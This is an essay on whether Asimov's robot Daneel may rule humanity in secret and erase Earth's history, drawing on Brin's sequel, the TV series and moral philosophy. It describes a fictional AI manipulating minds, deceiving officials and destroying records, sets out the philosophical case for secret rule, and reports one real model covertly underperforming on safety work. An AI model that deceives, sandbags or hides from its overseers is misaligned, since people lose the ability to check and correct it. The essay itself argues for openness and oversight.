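Brin's Daneel has not destroyed every record of the past. He gives Seldon *A Child's Book of Knowledge*, an encyclopedia published on one of the Settlers' planets in 2757. The book is illegal under the Archives Law, and it contains more early history than all the Empire's scholars could assemble. Seldon reads about Rome, Columbus, Einstein and Susan Calvin. He also learns that nearly a billion people escaped from Earth as it became uninhabitable.

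Daneel presents the book as something to keep Seldon busy in his old age. Seldon can use it to add a few thousand years of Earth's history to his equations, which might make them accurate to another decimal place or two. But if the data improve psychohistory, Seldon could have used them when he was inventing it. Daneel badly wanted the science, yet he didn't show Seldon the evidence until Seldon was dying.

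The encyclopedia also complicates the mystery of how people forgot Earth. It was written before most of the forgetting, but it already describes wars among the colonies. Seldon knows that a long dark age followed, in which scattered worlds lost touch and memories faded. Some of the loss was probably unplanned, but he can't tell how much, and he suspects he will have to look elsewhere for the answers.

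During Seldon's journey, rebels from a chaos world take over his ship and show him ancient vessels holding many capsules of data about humanity's past. Robots then seize the ship and, with Seldon's permission, destroy the capsules and the vessels.

This is a clearer case of erasure than anything Asimov describes, and here a human agrees to it. Brin had suggested on the panel that Daneel's robots might want human agreement because the older Laws still trouble them, even though they believe the Zeroth Law allows them to do as they think best. They therefore prefer to have a human order what they have already decided to do. He thought they had moulded Seldon to be obsessed with predictability, and had raised Trevize to believe he was always right so that he would approve their choice.

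Asimov's Daneel denies having influenced Trevize's decision, though Brin's rule about testimony allows Brin to disbelieve him. Seldon's permission is also questionable. He has real grounds for agreeing, since he understands chaos better than anyone else alive and has lost a son to it, but he has spent his career on a project that Daneel encouraged and misled him about. Nobody asks the Empire's other inhabitants for permission, though the history in the capsules was theirs too.

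### What Dors learns, and the trial that doesn't happen

While Seldon is travelling, Lodovic gives Dors an old robot head that belonged to Giskard, and it leads her to a discovery that turns her against Daneel. She still thinks Daneel was right about the Zeroth Law, but she is upset that he and Giskard went ahead "without consulting any humans at all," a passage quoted in Switzer's short review, *Foundation's Triumph* (2018).

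*Robots and Empire* qualifies this slightly, because the robots had heard Baley's deathbed advice and a roboticist's objection. But they never asked anyone whether they should adopt the Zeroth Law, and people who might have objected to its results never heard of it.

Carey thinks the lack of consultation made the robots' plan worse as well as less fair. She argues that the robots worked from incomplete facts, analysed them badly and never checked the results against what people wanted. She adds that the Laws prevent Daneel from distinguishing the safest path for humanity from the best one. The wording of the Laws supports her, since they forbid harm but give no weight to what people might gain by taking a risk. A human adviser could have told Daneel that some risks were worth taking.

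Near the end of the novel, a group of robots takes Seldon to Chica, on Earth. According to Asimov Reviews, the robots offer to send him five hundred years into the future, when Daneel will reveal his real plan, so that Seldon can "sit in judgement" on Daneel. The rival factions want Seldon because he is famous enough for his opinion to settle their quarrel.

Seldon would be an unusual judge of Daneel because he owes Daneel his wife, his protection and much of his life's work. That would normally disqualify him, but the concealment has been so successful that hardly any human knows enough about Daneel to judge him, and nearly everyone who does learned it from Daneel.

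Daneel and Hari Seldon's granddaughter, Wanda, stop the plan. In their last talk, Seldon bets Daneel that someone will still be publishing the *Encyclopedia Galactica* in a thousand years. He means that the Foundations will survive alongside Galaxia, Daneel's galaxy-wide mind, and will preserve some individuality. Seldon seems to win, since the novel's opening quotation comes from the encyclopedia's 117th edition, dated to year 1054 of the Foundation's calendar, more than five centuries after Trevize chose Galaxia.

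### Brin's case, and the critics'

Brin believes that Asimov was already dissatisfied with Daneel's secret rule. *Isaac Asimov, Karl Marx & the Hari Seldon Paradox* (Brin, 2023) compares Daneel's robots to the eunuchs of the Chinese court, who could run the empire without founding a dynasty. In a 2015 essay, Brin traces how Asimov reached this solution. Psychohistory could not handle every surprise, so Asimov added the Second Foundation to correct it. The Second Foundation would have become a hereditary ruling class, so he put robots above it. Then he saw that the robots had all the memory and free will, while their human "masters" had forgotten their past and could not control their future. On this reading, Gaia was Asimov's way of putting people back above their servants, and he was looking for a way to move beyond Gaia when he died.

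The sequence fits the order in which Asimov published the books, but its last step is a guess. *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon* reads the late novels very differently, arguing that Asimov's characters accept a galaxy-wide shared mind as the natural and desirable end of history. Brin says Asimov left plenty of hints about where he was going, but he heads that part of his essay "We'll never know for sure."

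Asimov's estate authorised all three novels, and Brin's page for *Foundation's Triumph* quotes Asimov's widow, Janet, as having liked that book a lot. The authorisation made the novels official and may mean they are in keeping with Asimov's work. It does not show that he would have written them, and none of their explanations settles what he meant.

Several reviewers thought the explanations had become excessive. A review on the page for Orbit's *Foundation's Triumph* blames Asimov for starting this by linking two series awkwardly and using vast conspiracies to explain the missing robots. Webb, in *David Brin's Foundation's Triumph* (2003), objects most to Brin's revelation that Joseph Schwartz, the time-travelling tailor of *Pebble in the Sky*, was Daneel's puppet all along. Webb thinks this makes Daneel "tiresomely meddlesome" and turns a very human story into a charade.

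In Brin's version, according to Carey, something churned and prepared the soil of nearly every inhabited planet, in a wave that moved just ahead of the settlers. Asimov Reviews mentions devices that have been controlling people's emotions from orbit around all twenty-five million worlds, and doubts that nobody would have noticed them in tens of thousands of years. Asimov's settlers did the hard work themselves, whereas Brin's had much of it done for them, and the orbiting devices kept them calm while they did the rest.

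Human characters have achieved less if hidden robots were behind more of the events in their history. Brin knew this and responded by having people eventually overcome chaos and outgrow Gaia as individuals. The Asimov Reviews critic loved the book for that alone. But for readers who agree with Webb, this better future doesn't make up for how the novel diminishes what people achieved in the past.

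### Robots on television

The Apple TV series *Foundation* has its own version of the hidden robots in Demerzel, who is more than eighteen thousand years old and serves a dynasty of emperors cloned from Cleon. She has no need to hide from her masters. Robotics Through Science Fiction's podcast *Apple TV+ Foundation* complains that she kills someone, which the First Law should prevent. Viewers wondered whether the Zeroth Law allowed it, but the podcast argues that the writers either threw out the Laws or got lazy.

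Most people in the series know as little about robots as Asimov's characters do. According to Inverse, a cult called the Inheritance hopes that robots will return and save humanity from darkness, much as Mother Rittah expected her hero Da-Nee to come back.

The third season ended with "The Darkness", which Rotten Tomatoes dates to 12 September 2025. An emperor destroys Demerzel's body, but an old robot skull in the palace then activates a link that lets robots share thoughts over great distances. In the last scene, according to SlashFilm's *Yes, You Know That Planet*, the signal reaches Kalle, whom earlier episodes had hinted was a robot, and a metal robot beside her. They are on the Moon, with Earth visible behind them.

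Asimov kept this discovery for the end of *Foundation and Earth*. David S. Goyer, who ran the series, told SlashFilm that he originally planned to hold it back until the end of the fourth season or the start of the fifth. Unlike Asimov's readers, viewers find out before any human character goes looking, and they don't yet know why the robots are there.

Goyer will not be the one to explain the concealment. Pak (2025), in *Foundation Season 4*, quotes him as saying that he has written no scripts for the next season and believes the new team is not following his plan. Apple (2025) announced the fourth season the day before the third ended, with production due to start in early 2026. Eddy (2026), in *May the Light Never Dim*, reported in September 2026 that the actor Lee Pace had finished filming it. Hernández Luján (2026), writing in late November in *Fundación temporada 4*, expects it on Apple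 TV in 2027.

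## Whether a benevolent machine may rule in secret

Daneel can be a sympathetic figure, even a tragic one, and still have no right to govern people who don't know he exists. The fairest test of his rule assumes that he means well, usually judges better than human rulers would, and told Trevize the truth. If secret rule is wrong even under those assumptions, his good intentions can't excuse it.

### Why a guardian might have to hide

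Daneel's defenders can point to the Spacers, who declined while robots openly looked after them. Even if Daneel had stayed in view and refused to do anybody's work, his presence might have done similar harm, because people who believe that someone far older and wiser is watching over them have less reason to make hard decisions well.

Asimov explores secret rule in *Second Foundation* (1953). The secret group of the title has defeated the Mule, a conqueror who controls people's emotions, so the people of Terminus now know it exists. Some of them relax because they expect it to rescue them again, while others hate it. Elkins's *Isaac Asimov's FOUNDATION Novels* quotes a line in which Dr Darell fights an enemy that "deprived him of the dignity of manhood by controlling his destiny". The group regains its secrecy by letting its enemies catch fifty of its agents and mistake them for the whole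 organisation.

Psychohistory supplies a more technical reason for secrecy. According to an encyclopedia entry in the first part of *Foundation* (1951), the science works only if the population is very large and "itself unaware of psychohistoric analysis", so that its reactions stay random. The sociologist Robert Dingwall quotes these conditions in *Isaac Asimov's Critique of Algorithmic Thinking* (Social Science Space, 2025). Individual quirks cancel out in a crowd only if people act more or less independently. A published forecast gives everybody the same news at once and may push them all the same way.

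This condition justifies Daneel's secrecy less than it seems to, because it requires hiding only the forecast, not the forecaster. Seldon tells an imperial court that the Empire will fall, and for centuries the people of Terminus know that he had a plan for them but not its details. The plan still works for a long time. Daneel could likewise have revealed himself as a robot and kept the equations private.

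A published forecast can still be correct, even if people react to it. Suppose 80 per cent of a planet's farmers will plant wheat if no forecast is published, but every ten points in a published forecast lead 5 per cent of all the farmers to switch crops because they expect low prices. If the forecaster announces 80 per cent, 40 per cent will switch and only 40 per cent will plant wheat. If she announces 53⅓ per cent, 26⅔ per cent will switch and the forecast will be correct. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecaster can find such a figure under fairly general conditions.

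The forecaster loses the 80 per cent by speaking. Secrecy therefore matters most to someone who wants one particular future, as Seldon and Daneel do. Someone who only wanted to predict correctly could often do so in public.

### Acts that are right only in secret

Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900), an English utilitarian, did more than any other philosopher to support Daneel's side. Utilitarians think the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Sidgwick accepts the awkward result that it may be right to do something in secret that would be wrong to do openly, and right to teach some people what it would be wrong to teach others. Philosophers call this position esoteric morality. Sidgwick's reason is that an act may do good once but harm if everybody copies it. An army might break a bridge by marching over it, he points out,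 but nobody would say that a single traveller tends to destroy it.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer's *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), which also appeared in Polish as *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013), defends Sidgwick against a century of critics and gives an example for each part of his claim. In one, a soldier with two small children has deserted, and the fixed penalty is life in prison. Only one or two trustworthy people know. The general quietly gives him duties behind the lines, orders him to say nothing and has the charge destroyed. If the story got out, other fathers would desert and the army would suffer, but as long as it stays secret, the children keep their father and nobody is harmed.

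De Lazari-Radek and Singer give another example that is harder to accept, in which a surgeon could let one patient die on the table and use his organs to save four others without anyone ever suspecting. They conclude that the killing would be right if the secrecy were perfect, though no one should ever recommend it, even in private. They add that real surgeons never have such certainty.

The general is a better model for Daneel than the surgeon, since the general and Daneel both depend on keeping a generous act quiet. But the general makes a single exception to rules he otherwise enforces in public, and the soldier knows about it and is grateful, while Daneel keeps a whole system of government secret. In Sidgwick's terms, he looks more like the army than the traveller.

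Sidgwick noticed that his doctrine ought to be kept secret too, since people who heard it would start granting themselves exceptions. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept the paradox and tell their readers it is good if they feel reluctant to agree. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, suspects that Singer already practises what he defends by asking the public for modest donations while believing that morality demands much more. Whether or not this is fair to Singer, anyone who openly approves of useful deception gives listeners a reason to doubt his reassurances. The same doubt applies to Daneel's assurance that he left Trevize's decision alone.

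### Saying the rule aloud

Immanuel Kant gave the classic argument against hidden policies in an appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He reasoned that if announcing a plan would make everybody resist it, they must be resisting because it threatens them with injustice. Modern philosophers have turned this into a general publicity condition, which says that supporters of a moral rule must be able to state it openly to the people it governs. Hooker (2010), in *Publicity in morality*, adds that people must be able to teach the rule to children and use it to justify themselves to others.

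Daneel's rule is hard to defend once it is stated openly. It would be something like "I will adjust your minds and arrange your history whenever I judge that humanity needs it." He stays hidden largely because he knows people would object to it.

Sidgwick replies that a maxim, the principle behind an act, can mention its own secrecy. A person may be willing for everybody to follow the principle "do this when hardly anyone will know or copy you". De Lazari-Radek and Singer likewise ask only that someone who acts in secret should accept others doing the same, just as secretly, in similar circumstances. Daneel could probably pass this test, since a robot devoted to the Zeroth Law would have no obvious objection to an even better hidden robot steering him. This version of the test is therefore too weak to protect the people both robots would rule.

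They also object to philosophers such as Bernard Gert, who make publicity part of the definition of morality, because a definition can't settle whether a secret act might sometimes be right. This objection seems correct, so the critics have to show what is wrong with secrecy.

A more practical problem with Kant's test is that many decent plans fail if announced. Police forces use unmarked cars, and auditors turn up without warning. But the public can know that the police use unmarked cars without knowing where the cars are tonight. A legislature can openly vote for a spy agency whose operations stay secret. In these cases citizens approve the policy, and they can later withdraw their approval.

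Daneel could have sought approval of this kind. In the time of *Robots and Empire* (1985), people knew what robots were and could have debated whether they wanted a hidden guardian. But by the middle of the Empire, the voters would have been dead for thousands of years, and their descendants would not have known there was anything to vote on. It is hard to see how anybody could renew consent to a secret policy.

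Kant admitted that a plan can pass his publicity test and still be unjust, because a ruler with overwhelming power can announce whatever he likes. A robot that openly declared itself dictator would pass. So even if Daneel should have come out of hiding, it doesn't follow that he would then have had the right to keep ruling.

### Government House

The philosopher Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences of colonial governors. The name suggests an official who follows one morality in private and teaches a simpler one to the people he governs. De Lazari-Radek and Singer describe white administrators sitting in cane chairs under a thatched roof, discussing how best to rule locals they never consult. Such men easily persuade themselves that what suits the empire is best for everybody.

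De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend secrecy in principle but give several reasons to avoid it in most real cases. Secret rulers miss the criticism that would expose a bad idea. Elites, whether nobles, Bolsheviks or men ruling women, find it easy to justify their privileges. Societies do better when people trust one another and share a code, which they have to teach to children openly. De Lazari-Radek and Singer treat these as reasons about probable results, so a strong enough case for secrecy could outweigh them.

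Daneel is less accountable than a colonial governor, though his admirers can say that he lacks a governor's temptations because he has no fortune to make and no race or family to favour. The people of a colony knew that somebody was governing them. They could petition the governor, mock him or rebel, and his own government could recall him. Daneel has no superior, and hardly any of the people he governs know that he is governing them.

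Käkelä notes how often the managers in Asimov's fiction end up hidden, and calls their work guardianship. He means the "constant management of the course of humankind" by enlightened individuals or other powers, who generally stand outside the society they manage. In his earlier article *Managing and Manipulating History*, he argues that the original *Foundation* stories hardly discuss whether the guardians are good, because their reliance on science makes their benevolence seem "as if automated". He also disputes the common idea that psychohistory makes the future inevitable. In his view, it reveals what is likely, somebody then decides what to do about it, and only the ruled experience the result as fate.

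Elkins is angrier about this. He thinks the novels hold ordinary people in contempt, and compares Asimov's ideal with that of Saint-Simon, the French utopian who wanted a council of geniuses, the Council of Newton, to direct humanity. Elkins points out that the masses in the novels would resent "a ruling class of psychologists", so the psychologists have a reason to hide that has nothing to do with statistics.

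Käkelä adds that much of the justification rests on urgency, since there is always a crisis and so never time to ask people. This bears on de Lazari-Radek and Singer's reply to Hooker, who condemns Sidgwick's approach as paternalistic duplicity but allows people to break ordinary rules to prevent a disaster. They imagine a clever soldier who rightly abandons a hopeless position while his simpler comrades obey orders and die. If he explained himself on television, other soldiers would start deserting posts that they could have held. He must lie to prevent that disaster, so Hooker's exception permits secret morality after all.

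An exception for emergencies would suit Daneel, since the Zeroth Law is close to a rule about preventing disasters, and over twenty thousand years he could nearly always point to a coming disaster. If his emergency power had no time limit and no one else judged what counted as an emergency, it would amount to ordinary power.

### Asking the people who pay

Miller (2004), in *The Greatest Good for Humanity*, gives a more sympathetic account of Asimov's guardians. Utilitarians have always had trouble calculating consequences, because nobody can work out how an act will affect everyone. Miller reads several of the main developments in Asimov's future history as a series of attempts at a better solution. On this reading, the Machines of "The Evitable Conflict" handle one planet's economy and psychohistory handles a galaxy. Gaia goes further because each part of it shares the experience of the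 others, so it hardly needs to calculate how a policy feels to people.

The first two solutions leave out the people concerned, and Cholbi (2021), in *What's wrong with esoteric morality*, explains why this may lead to the wrong answer as well as being disrespectful. He argues that any moral theory implies that certain people should bear certain burdens, and that nobody can properly judge how heavy a burden is without evidence from the person who carries it. He rejects several more familiar objections to secret moral theories, including that they are incoherent and that they must treat people unfairly. Those who keep a theory secret, he notes, needn't blame people for breaking rules they have never heard of.

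The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't know what it is like to be a parent until they become one, and Cholbi thinks the same is true of losing a home or watching a comrade die in battle. But sufferers can be wrong about their own case, as Dickens's Scrooge is when he finds ordinary decency too demanding, and memory distorts past experiences. So an inquiry has to begin with their testimony, but others may challenge it.

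Daneel cannot learn by reading minds whether an imperial citizen thinks the robot's rule is worth what he gives up for it, because the citizen has never heard of it. Daneel can sense what people feel, and he may well detect a grief more accurately than the grieving person could describe it, but he can only read opinions that people already have. He could find out what the citizen thinks by telling him about the rule, but then he would no longer be ruling that person in secret.

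Utilitarians disagree about whether such a citizen is worse off. Sidgwick believed that only conscious experience ultimately matters. If he was right, manipulation that nobody ever discovers is not harmful in itself. This fits Susan Calvin's explanation that the Machines kept silent because knowing the truth would hurt people. Other utilitarians think it matters whether people get what they want, even if they never find out. De Lazari-Radek and Singer give the example of a writer who wants honest opinions from his friends and gets kind ones instead. On this view, his life is worse for it, even though he is perfectly content.

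Most people presumably do not want a hidden power to adjust their minds. If the second view is right, doing so harms them even if they never find out, and secrecy only prevents them from complaining. Daneel's best defence is then that people want peace and survival more than they want independence. That may be true of many of them, but he hasn't asked them which they prefer. Brin's Dors makes a similar complaint about the Zeroth Law itself.

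### Mistakes that nobody can report

The Mule is the best evidence that Daneel's system makes serious mistakes. He conquers much of the galaxy and wrecks Seldon's predictions. *Foundation's Edge* (1982) reveals that he came from Gaia, the planet that exists because of Daneel. Millions of people suffered from an accident in a programme they knew nothing about, so they could not demand that anyone shut it down or make it safer.

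A defender can reply that one hidden group corrected the failure of another when the Second Foundation stopped the Mule. But the Second Foundation did not know where he came from, so it could only repair the damage he did, not deal with its source.

Some invented figures illustrate why correction matters. If a guardian makes one momentous decision per century for twenty thousand years and gets 99 per cent of the two hundred right, he has about a 13 per cent chance of never making a mistake and should expect two disasters. If he rules openly and people notice and reverse three quarters of his mistakes, the expected number of lasting disasters falls to one half, and the chance of none rises to about 61 per cent.

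Open rule has its own costs, of course. People might panic at the guardian's announcements, or become so dependent that they stop noticing anything. In general, if a secret ruler errs at rate *s*, an open ruler errs at rate *p*, and the public corrects a share *c* of the open ruler's errors, openness does better whenever

*p* × (1 − *c*) < *s*.

With the figures above, secrecy is better only if open rule would make the guardian more than four times as likely to err. Daneel may believe it would. The Spacers give him some evidence, since a society like Solaria would probably correct very little. But the Spacers had robots as servants, and nobody in the novels has tried living with a robot who advises, explains himself and can be overruled.

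Dingwall adds another reason for caution, that rules always need interpreting in circumstances their makers did not foresee. He reads the original trilogy as a satire on people who forget this. By the end of it, Seldon's recorded image has spoken to an empty room and given a message unrelated to the crisis at hand. Elkins thinks the trilogy is admiring where Dingwall thinks it is satirical. They may differ because Dingwall gives more weight to the Mule and Elkins to the Second Foundation, which puts the Plan back on course.

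### Orders that nobody can give

The Second Law was supposed to be a built-in remedy for some of these problems, because it lets people order a robot to stop or to explain what it is doing. But people cannot give such an order to a robot they do not know exists.

The Zeroth Law already allows Daneel to refuse an order that would endanger humanity, but hiding keeps people from giving the order in the first place. To refuse, a robot must weigh the order against the higher Law, and in Asimov's stories a serious conflict of this kind strains its brain. The person refused also learns that something is wrong. A hidden robot avoids both consequences and can truthfully say that it has hardly ever disobeyed.

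The wording of the Laws of Robotics leaves room for a robot to rule in secret. The First and Zeroth Laws forbid harm through inaction, but the Second Law covers only orders that human beings actually give, and it doesn't require a robot to be within earshot. By hiding, Daneel may therefore have kept to the letter of the Second Law while making it nearly useless.

In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), a robot hides out of obedience. An irritated man tells it to go and lose itself, and it hides among sixty-two others that look identical. Susan Calvin has great trouble finding it, although she knows that it is there, how many suspects she has and what makes it different. The Empire's citizens know none of this about Daneel.

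As Eto Demerzel, Daneel takes orders from the Emperor, so he still follows the Second Law to a small extent. But the Emperor believes his Chief of Staff is human, so he won't order him to give an account of his robots. The question of whether Demerzel is human comes up once, in the first part of *Forward the Foundation* (1993), when a politician named Joranum spreads the story that he is a robot. When a journalist asks Demerzel about it, he laughs, and the public concludes that he must be human.

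This episode is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that Demerzel's silence was harmless. People had found out the truth, asked exactly the right question and received a misleading answer from the only person who could settle it. Demerzel could truthfully argue that he was protecting the Empire from a demagogue.

### The protector god

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark sketches twelve ways the world might turn out after people build an AI far more intelligent than themselves. One of them, the "protector god" scenario, has a ruler much like Daneel. The AI looks after human happiness but intervenes only in ways that let people feel they control their own lives, and it hides so well that many of them doubt it exists.

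Tegmark sees some attraction in secret rule by a benevolent AI, but also several drawbacks. The AI has to let some preventable suffering happen, since too many rescues would reveal it. He compares this with the religious problem of why a good God permits evil. One traditional answer is that God wants to leave people free. In Tegmark's scenario the answer is that feeling free makes people happier, which offers them less than freedom itself. The AI also can't share its best technology. It can drop hints and wait for people to work things out, and it may have to hold back their science so that nobody can detect it.

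Daneel accepts the first of these harms on a huge scale. Even if Seldon's plan succeeds, people will live among warring kingdoms for a thousand years, a period that an open guardian might have shortened. If Daneel stays hidden so that people can develop by their own efforts, many will die in the wars for a benefit that mostly goes to others.

Both guardians also depend on people's mistaken belief that humans are in charge. Most people don't mind a similar deception when a friend secretly lets a child win at chess. They might object if the friend did this to an adult who then bet his house on his skill at the game.

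### What developers and the law now require

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 sets rules that are nearly the opposite of Daneel's. The models should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people they deal with, and even white lies are ruled out. Claude may decline to reveal something, but it should not pursue a hidden agenda. The constitution also includes a test that Kant would have recognised: if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

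Anthropic's reason for putting human oversight ahead of the model's own ethical judgment, at least for now, resembles the argument from error. Training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without realising it, and people need to be able to notice and correct this. In discussing power, the company asks whether those who hold it gained it fairly, whether others can check them, and whether they act openly. Daneel's rule is neither accountable nor open, and it is hard to say by what process he gained power.

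OpenAI deals with the Zeroth Law almost directly in the 2025 versions of its *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI tells them not to pursue hidden goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or gathering resources. They may consider the good of humanity when they interpret their instructions, but they should not act solely to benefit humanity unless told to.

Written rules don't guarantee behaviour, as Asimov's readers know. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that this was associated with the model's ethical doubts.

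The law is narrower than the companies' rules. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Some systems that the law authorises for fighting crime are exempt. The European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone other parts of the Act, but not this duty.

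The duty doesn't extend to everything the system is trying to do, so a machine could announce that it was an AI and still keep its plans for the galaxy to itself. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned AI that uses deceptive or subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A guardian certain that his adjustments did people good would not think the ban applied to him.

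Demerzel's laugh would be a simpler case for a European regulator, because a robot passing for human in public office is the kind of case the disclosure rule addresses. But Daneel's maker had been dead for some twenty thousand years, and the rule puts the duty to disclose on whoever supplies the system.

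## Whether a guardian may erase a people's past

A robot could hide for twenty thousand years without removing any records, or remove them while being open about what it was and what it planned. The Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" hide their control of the economy, but Asimov never has them tamper with an archive. Daneel's removal of Earth's records therefore needs its own justification.

Hiding is also easier to undo than removing records. If Daneel had only hidden himself, he could have come forward at any time, and historians could have compared his story with the documents. Because his robots took the documents, Trevize has almost nothing to check Daneel's confession against.

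### What went with the records

The loss of humanity's early history did little practical harm to a farmer in the Empire, but it hampered Hari Seldon's work on psychohistory, a science Daneel badly wanted. In *Prelude to Foundation* (1988), Seldon hopes to build psychohistory from a simpler society than the Empire, such as humanity's first world or first few worlds. He goes to Mycogen looking for a history that old and finds mostly legends. He eventually decides to use Trantor, whose hundreds of sectors differ enough to stand in for a galaxy.

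People also lost the history of what robots did during the settlement of the galaxy. Without it, they cannot ask whether the Settlers freely chose to go without robots or Giskard nudged them into it. Käkelä points out that Asimov's characters often gain control of a society through their knowledge of history. Daneel kept this knowledge and left others very little of it.

The most serious loss is the evidence that a robot let Earth become uninhabitable. Giskard had wiped the memories of both human culprits, so no archive ever held a confession, but other evidence would have existed. Sophia Quintana, the energy official, had helped two robots identify Three Mile Island, and a crowd had seen someone shoot at one of the robots. Earth's scientists must have measured the rising radiation. An investigator could have worked out when the rise began and who was visiting the island at the time.

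Earth's crust also held evidence, since anyone who landed with the right instruments could have found that the radiation came from uranium and thorium in the rock, which would have ruled out an ancient war as the cause. By hiding the planet's position, Daneel kept investigators from examining that evidence.

### A party to the case

Giskard made the decision about Earth, but Daneel had a share in it. Daneel had proposed the Zeroth Law, Giskard's only excuse, and he later took over Giskard's powers. An inquiry into Earth's ruin would have had to examine that Law, and perhaps whether any robot should go on applying it. Daneel had a conflict of interest when he removed the records such an inquiry would have needed, even if the rest of his rule was justified.

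Daneel's admirers can reply that, unlike an official who shreds files to hide a bribe, he gains nothing personally. He has no fortune or heirs, and he spends his life working for a species that doesn't know he exists.

Courts don't accept this reply from judges. In 1998 Britain's highest court ruled that the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet had no immunity from extradition, then set the ruling aside because one of the judges, Lord Hoffmann, was an unpaid director of a charity tied to Amnesty International, which had taken part in the case. Nobody suggested that he stood to make money. The court held that promoting a cause could disqualify a judge just as a financial interest would. The same reasoning applies to Daneel, who is more devoted to his cause than any human judge could be.

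Daneel, who controls the records, also has a personal stake in what they show. Doubt about Earth helped to destroy Giskard's brain, and the same might happen to Daneel if he ever concluded that Giskard was wrong and that Earth's ruin had harmed humanity for nothing. Asimov doesn't make this point about the records, but it follows from the way his robots work.

None of this shows that Daneel secretly thought Giskard was wrong. Courts sometimes assume that a person who destroys a document did so because it would have hurt his case, but the assumption is weaker if an innocent person might have destroyed it too. If guilty people always destroy the document and innocent people do so one time in ten, a missing document multiplies the odds of guilt by ten. Daneel wanted to hide from everybody, so he would have removed the records whether Giskard had been right or not, and their absence is no evidence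 either way.

With Earth's past erased, only Daneel can re-examine how the planet was ruined. That ruin was the best available test of whether robots make good forecasts on humanity's behalf, and he kept making such forecasts for thousands of years.

### Letting Earth go

David Rieff, an American writer who reported on the Bosnian war, has made a case for forgetting that could help defend Daneel. His book *In Praise of Forgetting* (2016) attacks the belief that remembering is always a moral act. According to Murray in *Book Review* (2016), Rieff argues that people will eventually forget everything anyway, that knowledge of past atrocities hasn't prevented new ones, and that the memory of an old injustice can lead to violence now.

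In the WNYC Studios radio interview *In Praise of Forgetting*, Rieff describes visiting an extreme Serb nationalist politician in Belgrade in 1993. As Rieff left, an aide gave him a folded piece of paper with only a date on it, 1453, the year the Ottoman Turks took Constantinople. The aide was using a 540-year-old defeat to justify the war in Bosnia.

Remembering Earth could also have led to violence. The Settlers already worshipped it in *Robots and Empire*, and in *Pebble in the Sky* zealots on Earth plan to release a virus that Earth's people can survive but the rest of the galaxy can't. They might have had less reason to do this if they hadn't believed they were the original and superior people.

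But the zealots also had a real grievance. The Empire's citizens despised Earth's people, which was easier because they had forgotten that their own ancestors came from Earth. If they had accepted Arvardan's theory, they would have known that the people of Earth were their distant cousins. In this case, forgetting probably made the conflict worse.

Rieff's argument also doesn't fit what Daneel's robots did. He distrusts collective memory, which uses the past for present purposes, and separates it from critical history, which investigates the past regardless of whom the findings help. The robots took the documents a critical historian would need and left legends such as Comporellon's.

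The forgetting that Rieff praises happens in the open. He says that Northern Ireland's two communities largely agreed to disagree about the past, and each still flies its own flag. He has also cited the Edict of Nantes of 1598, with which Henry IV tried to end France's religious wars. It ordered people to treat the troubles as if they had not happened, but they knew what they were supposed to stop talking about. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose journal published a later essay by Rieff, describes his position as a conscious choice to allow silence in public spaces.

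In that essay, *And if there was also a duty to forget* (2019), Rieff says that societies should remember where they can and forget where nothing else is safe. He leaves room for hope that the need to remember will one day override the decision to forget, which is possible only if somebody has kept the records. According to Murray, Rieff does not defend hiding historic crimes. In a note to the essay, he calls appeals to forget "the last moral refuge of some of the vilest people on Earth".

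Daneel's timing is also a problem. Rieff recommends forgetting when memory is dangerous. But if Trevize is right that the documents disappeared recently, by then nobody had fought over Earth for thousands of years, and few people were even curious about it.

### Who should remember it

The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit begins his book on the subject with an army colonel who forgot the name of a soldier killed under his command. According to the Hoover Institution's review, the colonel's admission caused public outrage, and Margalit wondered whether the man had an obligation to remember.

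Margalit, in *The Ethics of Memory* (2002), answers by distinguishing thick relations from thin ones. People have thick relations with their family, friends and compatriots, and thin ones with strangers, with whom they share only their humanity. Thick relations involve caring, and a person can't forget someone he cares about without ceasing to care. The duty to remember therefore applies mostly within thick relations, and even there it is conditional. In a passage that The New York Review of Books quotes, Margalit compares it to the medical advice that you ought to exercise if you want to be healthy.

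On this view, most of the galaxy owes Earth very little. Its quadrillions of people, spread over millions of planets, have no thick relations with one another, let alone with ancestors who left Earth hundreds of generations ago. The islanders of Alpha do have such a tie to Earth's last inhabitants, and they have kept the story.

Margalit makes an exception for gross crimes against humanity. These crimes attack the idea that people owe each other anything simply as human beings, so he thinks everyone should keep at least a minimal memory of them. Amadiro and Mandamus's plan to make a planet of billions uninhabitable surely qualifies. Under this exception, Daneel would not be allowed to remove the evidence of the crime, but people wouldn't necessarily have to remember Earth's position or its poetry.

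Margalit also argues that in a modern society, institutions such as archives keep shared memories alive, and each person only has to help make sure that somebody maintains them. The Galactic Library's staff did this for everyone else, so when the robots removed its records of Earth, they prevented the whole galaxy from carrying out whatever duty it had to remember.

Daneel plans for Galaxia to be a community bound by care, with a single memory that everybody shares, though Margalit doubts that humanity as a whole could ever become such a community. But Galaxia's model is Gaia, whose memory doesn't include who arranged its founding.

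Pablo de Greiff, then the UN special rapporteur on truth and justice, argued against Rieff in the International Center for Transitional Justice's *Online Debate* (2016). He proposed that we have to remember whatever we can't reasonably expect our fellow citizens to forget. This is a good test soon after a war, when the victims are alive and can speak for themselves. It works badly in Daneel's case, because the more thoroughly a guardian erases something, the fewer citizens remain who could object to forgetting it.

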